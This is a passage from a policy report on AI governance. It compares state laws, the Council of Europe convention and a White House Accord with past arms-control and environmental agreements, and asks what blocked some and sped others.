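5. **Other legislatures copy the duty and add to it.** New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on large developers. Illinois went further with SB 315 and required safety audits, which brings in somebody other than the company to check.

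The fourth step changes less than it may seem to, because California still lets each developer decide how much risk is too much. The state can punish a developer for departing from its own thresholds or for making false statements about them. This is a clever solution for a legislature that lacks technical expertise, but the weaknesses that Stelling and colleagues found in the voluntary frameworks can carry over into the legal ones. If a framework is too vague for an outsider to identify a breach, a prosecutor will struggle to identify one too.

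SB 53 also lets a company revise its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and it did not forbid the change. California therefore requires companies to be open about their promises but still allows them to weaken what they promised.

The sequence was not inevitable either. The practice spread because several leading companies already followed it, so a law requiring it changed little for them and might burden a less careful rival. None of the four texts requires a company to stop development when a competitor would not. The Illinois audits are the clearest case of legislators adding something most developers did not already do, and it is too early to judge how they work. Nobody has yet published a study of compliance with these laws comparable to the one on the White House promises.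 Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory rules work better, and the newest statutes are too recent to have added much.

### The Council of Europe's convention

Governments can also begin with a treaty and leave each country to write the detailed rules, as the Council of Europe's convention does. Its parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Their duties include maintaining measures to identify and reduce risks, giving people seriously affected by an AI system a way to complain, and reporting to a Conference of the Parties on what they have done. These duties are legally binding, but most let the government choose the measure, so an outsider would often find it hard to say that a party had fallen short.

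The convention is weakest for frontier models. Under Article 3 of the Council of Europe's text, its duties apply directly to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For all other companies, a party need only address the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose. The European Commission (2025) explained when it proposed ratification that a party can either apply the convention's obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway declared that it would apply the principles and obligations to private companies, the European Union will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures.

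Three exemptions narrow the convention further. It does not cover national defence or activities that protect national security interests, whoever carries them out. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. A laboratory could therefore train a model with dangerous abilities and keep it in-house for months without the convention applying, although the Seoul commitments call for companies to assess the risk during this period. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that the unclear duty on private companies makes the law less predictable. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions to limit the convention's effect but considers its flexible, technology-neutral principles a strength.

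The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026: the European Union, 15 members of the Council of Europe, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, so the convention needs four more ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins with the fifth ratification. For the convention to be in force when the G20 meets in Manchester, that ratification would have to arrive by the end of July 2027.

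One reason for delay may be the Conference of the Parties, which would start work once the convention takes effect. According to Portfolio, it would interpret the text and monitor how countries apply it, and could over time develop shared expectations of what the broad wording requires. It is not a court and cannot punish anyone, but governments that signed because the wording was broad may not want those expectations to develop soon.

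### The White House Accord

The United States government has gone back to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

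The companies agreed to four layers of control, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Internal controls monitor models during training and use, especially for abilities related to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. They are also meant to stop models from hacking into other systems. An internal team and an independent external auditor each check that these controls work. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

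Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms for the companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to the text, the Accord's measures might become law "over time".

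As signed, the Accord failed the five-part test on dates and measurement. It named no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories were to meet regularly and work out standards themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, since competitors would be agreeing on how to run their businesses.

The dates came two months later. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies met on 3 December 2026 and set the following milestones:

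| Milestone | Date | Wording in the White House statement |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team formed and external auditor hired | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
| Process for introducing internal controls announced | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
| Minimum standards for internal controls in place | 31 January 2027 | The signatories "committed" |
| First board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The companies "will aim" |

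This is a real improvement, and it took one meeting. Whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31 has a yes-or-no answer. The Accord is still less precise about what the auditor must examine, so a company could hire a respected firm on time, give it a narrow task and meet the milestone. The auditor also reports to the company's own board, so the public may learn that an audit took place without learning what it found. A company that misses a date still faces no consequence beyond embarrassment, and the date for the board committee is only a target.

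The White House promises of 2023 included external red-teaming and rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, but created no way to monitor compliance. The Accord adds an independent auditor to assess whether each company's controls work. Crowell & Moring see the same idea in California's new laws on validating AI auditors and in the FRONTIER Act now before Congress. If Congress passes that bill, a voluntary practice will again have preceded the legal duty, although the states, with Illinois ahead on audits, would have shaped the law as much as the Accord did.

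### Which promises companies keep

Companies have the best record on promises to do something visible that they already had reason to do. Every company that made the White House commitments described what its models could do, and 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories published a framework. Companies have a much poorer record on promises that require spending money or giving up secrecy, such as protecting weights or giving officials non-public information. The most demanding promise was to stop, and the company that had made it most prominently dropped it under competitive pressure.

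Deadlines seem to help companies keep voluntary promises. The Seoul frameworks multiplied in the year of their deadline, and reports under the Hiroshima code arrived around the first closing date and then stopped. But no one has compared similar promises with and without a deadline, and in both examples a summit or launch event also put pressure on companies.

The evidence for visibility is weaker than it looks, because researchers scored companies on what they had published. Under that method, a promise to publish something will nearly always score higher than a promise to guard something, even if companies keep both equally well. To check whether they do, outside researchers would need access to the companies' internal records, which they have not had so far. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state from the start what evidence would prove that a company has kept them, such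 as a report on each promise after six months. Governments could include such a clause in a summit text without waiting for a treaty, and a company that keeps its promises would need little more than the time to write the report.

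## What blocked comparable agreements on other technologies?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no provisions for verification, in which other states or a body they trust check that members are complying. Its members have been trying to add such provisions since the 1990s. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and since 2023 they have held summits on how armed forces should use AI.

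These efforts stalled at different points. The United States rejected the protocol on biological weapons when its text was nearly complete. States in the talks on autonomous weapons have still not agreed to negotiate a treaty. The summits on military AI produced texts quickly, but first China and then the United States stopped endorsing them.

### Biological weapons

Under the convention, a state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. By 2001 no state had made such a complaint. The Carnegie Endowment describes the convention as essentially "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol, an additional treaty that would have created legally binding checks.

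By July 2001 negotiators had a 218-page compromise text from their chairman, Tibor Toth. It would require each state to declare the laboratories and plants most relevant to the ban on biological weapons. A new international organisation would check the declarations for gaps and send staff to a few sites chosen at random. If a declaration looked wrong, the organisation would write to the government, then call a meeting, and visit the site only if doubts remained. A state that suspected a violation could also request a full investigation.

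*The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) reports that speakers representing more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states supported this text on 23 and 24 July. The United States rejected it on 25 July, when its negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that his government could not support the text, "even with changes" (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

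Mahley's main argument was that the checks would not find anything. The negotiators had used the chemical weapons treaty as their model, which he thought did not suit biology. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants, and these need recognisable equipment because the substances are toxic and corrosive. An undeclared plant of this kind would itself be suspicious. In biology, almost any facility of some size could be diverted to weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of potentially relevant sites, and they changed often. States could therefore declare only an almost random selection of sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those. Most visits would also go to the countries with the most biological research, which were the least likely to be making weapons. American officials had considered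 the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce reliable information.

Mahley then weighed this small benefit against the risk of exposing secrets. A plant's capacity reveals the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment can show why it is more efficient than a rival's. A company could hide such details from visitors, but a competitor or a hostile government might then present the secrecy as a sign of guilt. He added that the United States had described the most extensive biological defence programme of any participant, and so had the most national security information at risk.

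Pearson and colleagues considered these objections illogical. Declarations would not have to contain confidential business information, and a typical developed country would declare only tens of facilities. The United States would receive at most seven visits a year, a tiny fraction of the inspections its own regulators carried out. Other countries with biological defence programmes did not expect the protocol to harm them. Pearson and colleagues also noted that in 1994 the United States had itself proposed a legally binding system with on-site checks at short notice.

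The two sides were using different standards. Mahley asked whether the protocol would catch a country that was cheating, while Pearson and colleagues compared it with the existing convention, which had no checks. The figure of seven visits supports both arguments, because so few visits would put few secrets at risk but would also be unlikely to uncover a hidden programme. On detection, Mahley's case seems stronger, because a list of tens of facilities leaves out most of the places where a government could run such a programme. The protocol would still have been useful, because it would have given governments a way to ask questions about a suspicious site and get answers, which they still lack.

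Support for the protocol may also have been weaker than the number of speeches suggests. According to the Acronym Institute, some diplomats suspected that other delegations expected the United States to reject the text anyway and had rushed to endorse it to "score cheap points".

Pearson and colleagues urged the other states to take the protocol text to the UN General Assembly and continue without the United States. The protocol needed 65 ratifications, which would probably take at least four years and leave time to persuade the United States. Most countries were unwilling to continue, Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. The delegations could not even agree on a report of their meeting, because they disagreed over whether it should blame the United States.

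Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when the convention's members set up a working group on seven subjects. The group works by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in its recent sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). It failed to finish its report in December 2025. At their annual meeting a few days later, the members could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the official record published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

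The latest result is more encouraging. When the group's ninth session ended on 21 August 2026, delegations had agreed 93.5% of the draft report, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). However, the nearly finished part on verification lists topics that future discussions might cover and would not establish inspections. Agreement on individual paragraphs is provisional until members accept the whole report. Exports also remain deeply contested, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Some states want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep the right to refuse dangerous transfers. Mahley had complained about the same dispute in 2001, when some delegations demanded an end to separate export controls in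 return for accepting checks.

### Autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal or a procedural decision. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News, 2026) reports that Russian objections to the procedural rules forced several formal meetings to be cancelled during the November 2026 review conference.

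Countries can reach agreement under the consensus rule, as the members of the CCW did in 1995 when they banned blinding laser weapons. They have restricted very little since then, although they adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003.

Blinding lasers were much easier to define than autonomous weapons. States at the talks still differ over which weapons count as autonomous. A remotely piloted drone has a human operator who chooses the target, but some air defence systems can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for an order, and countries that own them don't want to ban them by accident. A definition can also be so narrow that a government could support a ban without giving up anything it planned to build. In 2018, for example, China proposed to count only lethal weapons that act without human intervention throughout and that nobody can stop once they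 are running.

A group of government experts has tried to avoid this problem with a draft known as the rolling text. It describes an autonomous weapon roughly as one that can select and attack a target without further human intervention. States would prohibit such weapons if no one could use them without breaking the laws of war, and restrict the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that directly target people (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). It is harder to decide how much human judgement the remaining weapons need. A soldier who approves a list of targets in the morning has some control over an attack in the afternoon, but by then one of the people on the list may have surrendered.

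Around 100 countries want legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them. Votes in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, show wide support for some kind of agreement. The Assembly passed its first resolution on these weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a new resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). These resolutions do not legally oblige anyone to stop building a weapon, so a government gives up little by voting for one. Fewer countries would probably accept a strict treaty.

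The review conference met from 16 to 20 November and had to decide what the experts should do next. Løvold describes the first two proposals in the table, and WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) describes the American one.

| Proposal | Task | Time | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiate a draft protocol | 25 days of talks, with a draft in 2027 | Binding |
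| Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee | Negotiate a draft protocol | 15 days of talks a year, with a draft by 2028 | Binding |
| United States | Draft guidelines | Five years | Not binding |
| Adopted on 21 November 2026 | "Elaborate by consensus" an instrument | Two years | Left open |

Delegates at UN talks on "killer robots" argued through the night, largely over single words. Some refused to accept "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference replaced it, according to its president, Julien Thöni, in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts who produce the text will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. They must work by consensus, so any member can still block the text.

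Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The mandate improves on an open-ended discussion because it names a group, a task and a date. But the experts could meet it with non-binding guidelines, and if they produce nothing by 2028, no state will clearly have broken a promise. An Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), says that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop these weapons, which would explain why both resisted stronger language.

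The Greek site InfoCom reported in November 2026 that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare talks outside the CCW. Supporters of a landmine ban succeeded by holding talks outside it.

### Military AI

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, avoid both the consensus rule and the fight over binding law. The host circulates a text that is not legally binding, and each government decides whether to endorse it. The texts cover a broader range of military uses of AI than the Geneva talks do, including intelligence analysis and advice to commanders.

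| Summit | Text | States endorsing | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60, including the United States and China | Israel attended without endorsing; the hosts did not invite Russia |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60, including the United States | China, among about 30 states present; Russia was again absent |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 present | The United States and China |

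The first text mostly invited governments to keep discussing responsible use. The Seoul text was more specific and called for humans to remain involved in decisions about using nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it. In A Coruña, the number of endorsements fell by about 40%, and neither of the two leading AI powers endorsed the text.

No single state could block these texts, and the texts did not require inspections or create legal duties. The United States and China stayed out anyway. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to limit themselves while their adversaries moved ahead. Anthropic made a similar argument for dropping its promise to pause, although an army that falls behind has more to lose than a company does.

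The change of administration in Washington is another possible reason. The United States endorsed the first two texts under President Biden, and the third summit was the first under President Trump. The change would not explain why China withdrew its support in 2024. The REAIM record shows that governments can refuse even a voluntary text, but not why each of them did.

### Six obstacles

The three cases contain six separate obstacles. Some are stronger for frontier AI than others.

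| Obstacle | Clearest case | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| One state can veto the result | Autonomous weapons | At the G20, yes; among a group of willing states, no |
| States cannot define what the rule covers | Autonomous weapons | Partly |
| Civilian and military work look alike | Biological weapons | Yes for using models, less so for training the largest ones |
| Inspection exposes secrets | Biological weapons | Yes |
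| Leading states want to keep their lead | Military AI | Yes |
| Technology moves faster than the talks | Autonomous weapons | Yes, especially for technical limits |

Whether one government can veto an agreement depends on the forum. The G20 has the same consensus rule as the CCW, so a single government could weaken or block the Manchester text. Willing states could avoid this by forming a coalition agreement, but one that left out the United States or China would miss many of the developers whose models matter most. Formal rules are also only part of the difficulty. In the biological weapons talks, most states did not want to proceed without the Americans after July 2001, even though they could have tried.

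It should be easier to define which AI models an agreement covers than to define autonomous weapons. The European Union and California already use training compute to decide which models fall under their strictest rules. This threshold is crude, but a company can tell whether it has crossed it. Burnham's principle of human control leaves its key term as vague as the Geneva drafts do. A summit text would therefore do better to define duties by something measurable, such as a model's training compute or the hours since an incident.

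Mahley's comparison between chemistry and biology helps show what governments could inspect in AI. Training one of the largest models needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town. These sites resemble chemical plants in that they are few and hard to hide. The work done inside them is more like biology, because the same chips can train a model for a hospital or an air force, and the same model can find a software flaw for someone who wants to repair it or exploit it. Once a model exists, people can also adapt it and run it on much smaller equipment. Inspectors could therefore count data centres far more easily than they could prove that nobody was using them for a forbidden purpose.

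A leak of secrets during an inspection may hurt AI companies more than it would have hurt drug companies. A visitor who learned how a vaccine plant arranged its tanks would still have to build a plant, while someone who copied a model's weights would have the product itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have let their own government's AI safety institute test their models, but they might refuse the same access to officials from a rival state. Strict limits on inspection might not be enough to secure an agreement, since in the biological weapons talks Mahley rejected even a system with few visits and strong protection for confidential information.

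The wish to keep a lead is harder to document, since governments seldom give it as their reason. Mahley came close when he argued that the country with the largest biological defence programme had the most to lose. In Geneva, the states that resisted binding rules include leading developers of autonomous weapons, and the REAIM texts lost the support of the two leaders in AI. Of the six obstacles, this one seems to apply most strongly to frontier models. The United States and China would bear most of the burden of a strict rule because their companies build most of the models, and each would worry that the other was cheating.

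Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer, who also chairs the working group on biological weapons, complained in Geneva that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Speed does make some rules harder to write. A limit based on today's AI training methods could be out of date before enough countries had ratified it. But speed did not stop the biological weapons protocol. Negotiators had a complete text after six and a half years, and it failed because the United States objected to the whole approach. The 1972 ban on biological weapons has also stayed relevant through half a century of new biology because it covers hostile purposes in general rather than a list of techniques. An AI agreement could combine such a broad duty with technical limits that experts update every year.

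### The case that political will was missing

Another explanation is that governments do not want to agree, and that procedure and technology are mostly excuses. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the biological weapons working group can reach agreement if all delegations have the political will. Pearson and colleagues argued similarly in 2001, when they warned the other states that abandoning the protocol would show they lacked the will to act without the United States.

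American policy in the 1990s supports this view. In 1998 the United States joined 28 other countries in a paper that backed declarations, visits and investigations. As late as July 2000, it and the other members of the G8 group of major industrial powers promised to finish the protocol as early as possible in 2001. Over the following year, Bush replaced Clinton as president, while the biology changed little. According to Whitehair and Brugger, Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, wrote that Clinton's team would have "embraced" the protocol. Colin Powell, Bush's secretary of state, said that Clinton's team would probably have rejected it too. Some Americans wanted the protocol despite seeing its faults. A summary published with Mahley's congressional testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), says that another witness, Leonard,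 thought an imperfect protocol would still make the United States safer.

States agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995 under the same consensus rule the CCW has now, which suggests that the rule alone does not block agreement. Fear of inspections does not explain every refusal either, since governments withheld their support at REAIM although nobody had asked them to accept inspectors.

But political will is partly a judgement about an agreement's drawbacks and whether it would work. Mahley rejected inspectors for biology in the same speech in which he affirmed American support for the chemical weapons treaty, which already had them. A general dislike of inspection can't explain both positions. He gave a technical reason for the difference, which was that inspectors could recognise a chemical plant but not a weapons programme in an ordinary biology laboratory. Better methods of checking might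 therefore have made the protocol acceptable to at least some of its opponents. The appeal to political will also becomes circular if the only sign of it is that states agreed, because its absence will then "explain" every failure.

Stated willingness is not enough either. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to strengthen the biological weapons ban with an AI-based verification system. This seemed to reverse two decades of American opposition to verification. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* was sceptical. A promise to develop a system leaves open who would run it, what data it would use and which sites it would cover, the same questions on which the earlier talks failed.

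Procedure and technology therefore partly determine how much political will an agreement needs. A host can reduce the amount needed by basing the agreement on something that can be counted, limiting the secrets that companies must reveal, and letting willing states start without the rest. The host has much less influence over whether a leading power believes that restraint would make it lose its lead.

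The biological weapons working group's last scheduled session, from 7 to 11 December 2026, will be a small test of the argument about political will. The consensus rule will be the same as in August, and the science will be essentially the same. If delegations settle the remaining 6.5% of the text that week, the most likely reason is that some governments decided to give way.

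## How were some international agreements reached quickly?

Governments have sometimes agreed on difficult subjects much faster than they did in the weapons talks. In July 1963, three governments took ten days to write a treaty banning most nuclear tests. In 1986, governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came two and a half years after a treaty that had set no such limits. At a summit in London in April 2009, the G20 created a new body to monitor the financial system.

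All four agreements were less sudden than they looked. The negotiators left out the issues they could not settle, and they came to the final meeting with a text, or at least a plan.

### The test ban of 1963

The talks behind the Partial Test Ban Treaty began in May 1955, and public fear of radioactive fallout kept them going. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll had exploded with almost twice its expected force and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon (U.S. State Department, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*). The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

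Disagreement over inspections blocked a complete ban for eight years. A test in the open air releases debris that other countries can detect, but an underground test can look like an earthquake on their instruments. In 1958 a conference of experts concluded that about 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The Americans and the British wanted to send inspectors to investigate suspicious tremors. By early 1963 the two sides were only a few visits apart. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered two or three a year, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev feared spying, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

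Leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed the need for inspectors. The United States had suggested this without success in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev accepted the idea in a speech on 2 July 1963. Thirteen days later he received the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, in the Kremlin and withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. He said American assurances about spying reminded him of a cat that promises to eat only mice and not the bacon. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that both sides then handed over draft treaties. The Western draft was nearly a year old.

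Only two of the three negotiating governments had to be persuaded. Harriman reported in *Telegram 233 from London, July 12* that the British representative, Lord Hailsham, had instructions to accept whatever the Americans and the Soviets agreed. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July, and the three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. It took effect on 10 October, after the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

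Underground tests were the largest omission, but the negotiators dropped other issues too. Khrushchev agreed to remove a reference to France, which was testing its own weapons and was not part of the negotiations. He also wanted a non-aggression pact but did not insist on it. The Western draft had allowed explosions for peaceful purposes, but the final treaty forbids these too, because governments could not easily tell them from weapons tests. This ban was feasible in 1963 because few people depended on peaceful nuclear explosions. Civilian and military AI can also be hard to tell apart, but governments could hardly ban every large model.

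The two powers were also both concerned about China, which was developing a nuclear bomb. Kennedy hoped a treaty would pressure China to stop. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China within the communist movement by getting as many other countries as possible to join the treaty, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

Each party to the treaty checks the others with its own technical means, as NTI explains; the treaty did not create an inspectorate. An underground test breaks the treaty only if it sends radioactive debris across the border, which happened several times on both sides. For years a "gentlemen's agreement" spared both governments public criticism over this, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). The United States did complain publicly about a Soviet test in February 1987, but officials would not give details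 of the fallout because these would have shown how they gathered intelligence (Papers Past's *Soviet N-test attacked*). A country that relies on its own instruments may therefore detect a breach but be unable to prove it to others.

The treaty achieved its main purpose of reducing fallout, although France tested above ground until 1974 and China until 1980. It did little to slow the arms race. Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* describes how Kennedy won over his military chiefs by promising them aggressive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. They add that the treaty weakened public pressure for a complete ban, because it ended the tests that people could see. Governments did not finish a comprehensive treaty until 1996.

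### Reporting nuclear accidents after Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material over much of Europe. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to have new agreements drafted. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and adopted two texts by consensus, one on early notification of an accident and the other on help afterward, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's General Conference adopted both on 26 September.

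The notification convention came into force a month later. It could do so quickly because only three states had to join, and a state could bind itself by signature alone. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so on the first day. Three parties are few for a worldwide warning system, but the low threshold meant that willing governments did not have to wait for parliaments elsewhere to approve it. The convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

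The duty to notify depends on three conditions in the text of the United Nations' *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986):

- The accident involves one of the listed facilities or activities, such as a reactor, a fuel plant, a waste store or a shipment of nuclear fuel.
- It releases radioactive material or is likely to.
- The release has crossed or may cross a border, and could matter for radiation safety in another state.

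The state must then "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must promptly add whatever it knows about the cause, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and any steps to protect people nearby, and it must keep this information up to date. A government can therefore start with an incomplete report, which is sensible because finding the cause of an accident may take months. Every party also names a contact point that is available at all times.

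The convention specifies what a report must contain more precisely than when a state must make one. It requires notification "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours. It also sets no level of radiation above which a release counts as significant, so the state where the accident happened makes the first judgement. While the experts were meeting in August 1986, the West German state of Saarland complained that France had been slow to report a fire at its Cattenom nuclear plant, six miles from the border. The French replied that the fire was minor and had lasted 15 minutes (Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl's Legacy*). A fire that releases no radioactive material does not trigger the convention, even if it worries neighbouring states.

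The drafters also left out nuclear weapons. According to the same newspaper comment, the great powers reportedly opposed including fallout from weapons tests. States "may" report accidents outside the convention's main list, but need not. The convention provides for no inspectors or fines. A dispute can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may refuse both when it joins. In practice, neighbours must rely largely on their own radiation monitors to discover that a state has not reported an accident.

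Even so, experts from 62 states, including some from both Cold War blocs, reached consensus in less than four weeks. The talks on autonomous weapons also require consensus and have taken more than ten years. The Vienna experts had an easier task, because neither convention required anyone to close a reactor or give up a weapon. Governments with nuclear industries also needed to restore public confidence. Indonesia told the agency's special session that Chernobyl had dealt "a near-fatal blow" to nuclear energy, and it was ready to sign both conventions immediately (IAEA).

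### The Montreal Protocol

The Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985 obliged its parties to protect the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation, but set no limits on the chemicals that damage it. New evidence soon suggested that these chemicals were depleting the layer significantly. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. The Montreal Protocol, which set the limits, opened for signature on 16 September 1987, according to the UN Environment Programme's *1987 Montreal Protocol Final Act* (1987).

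The final conference lasted only three days, but delegates arrived with the seventh revision of a draft. UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), dated two months earlier, still had brackets around the words for the chemicals in its title, the usual sign that negotiators have not agreed. UNEP's executive director had put in the figures himself after informal consultations in Brussels at the end of June (UNEP). One bracketed paragraph would have frozen production and imports of two halons, which are fire-extinguishing chemicals, at their 1986 levels. Delegates could change or accept this specific proposal, so they did not have to begin by arguing about what kind of limit they wanted.

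The first cuts were modest. Industrial countries agreed to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and freeze their consumption of halons. Developing countries had more time. The protocol left out a complete phase-out, a procedure for dealing with members that broke the rules, and the fund that later helped poorer countries comply.

Three of the protocol's articles, listed in UNEP's *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), made up for the weak start:

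1. **Scheduled revision.** Article 6 required the parties to review the limits regularly in the light of new science. They first tightened them in London in 1990. Negotiators in 1987 could therefore accept half a solution without making it permanent.
2. **Trade measures.** Article 4 restricted trade in the controlled chemicals, and in some products connected with them, between members and non-members. A country that stayed out risked losing customers for its refrigerators, so it could not simply take over the business that members had given up.
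3. **Reporting.** Article 7 required members to report data on the chemicals. Production, imports and exports are measured in tonnes, and one country's exports should match another's imports, which makes a false figure easier to notice.

The protocol's preamble, as published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1990), mentions controls that governments had already adopted nationally and regionally. The United States had banned most spray cans containing CFCs in 1978. The ban showed that people could manage without CFCs in one common use, but it also left America with fewer easy cuts to make than its competitors.

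So far, the AI summits compare poorly with this sequence, which their defenders could cite because a vague text came first and a precise one later. Governments had numerical limits on production thirty months after Vienna, whereas the summit texts had become weaker by May 2026, thirty months after Bletchley.

### The G20 in London, April 2009

G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board in London on 2 April 2009, during the worst financial crisis since the Second World War. The board brings together national authorities to look for dangers to the financial system and coordinate regulation. Gordon Brown, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the summit. Andy Burnham hopes to reuse the summit's model for AI, according to a Politico analysis reported by the Greek news site Enikos.

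Much of the work came before the summit. The leaders had adopted an action plan at their first crisis meeting, in Washington in November 2008, and in London they published a progress report on each of its 47 actions (G20's *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009)). Finance ministers and central bankers had met on 14 March to prepare the summit. The Board also had a predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, whose members had experience of working together.

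On the day itself, the leaders agreed to rename the Forum, strengthen its mandate and expand its membership. The new Board would include all G20 countries, the Forum's existing members, Spain and the European Commission (G20's *London Summit* (2009)). The leaders also agreed a $1.1 trillion programme to support the world economy, according to UNSW's *Second G20 Leaders' Summit*. Guebert counted 88 commitments in the main communiqué (*The G20 London Summit Commitments*). Such decisions need leaders, because a committee of officials cannot promise that much money or decide which countries get a seat.

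The summit left the detailed rules for banks to later meetings and national legislatures. It did not produce a treaty, so no government could take another to court for failing to regulate its banks. The main check was the progress report, in which the G20 assessed its own work. By 5 September, its finance ministers had reported that the Board had expanded its mandate and membership (G20's *Declaration on Further Steps to Strengthen the Financial System* (2009)). This was one of the easiest London promises to check, but keeping it did not show whether countries then regulated their banks better.

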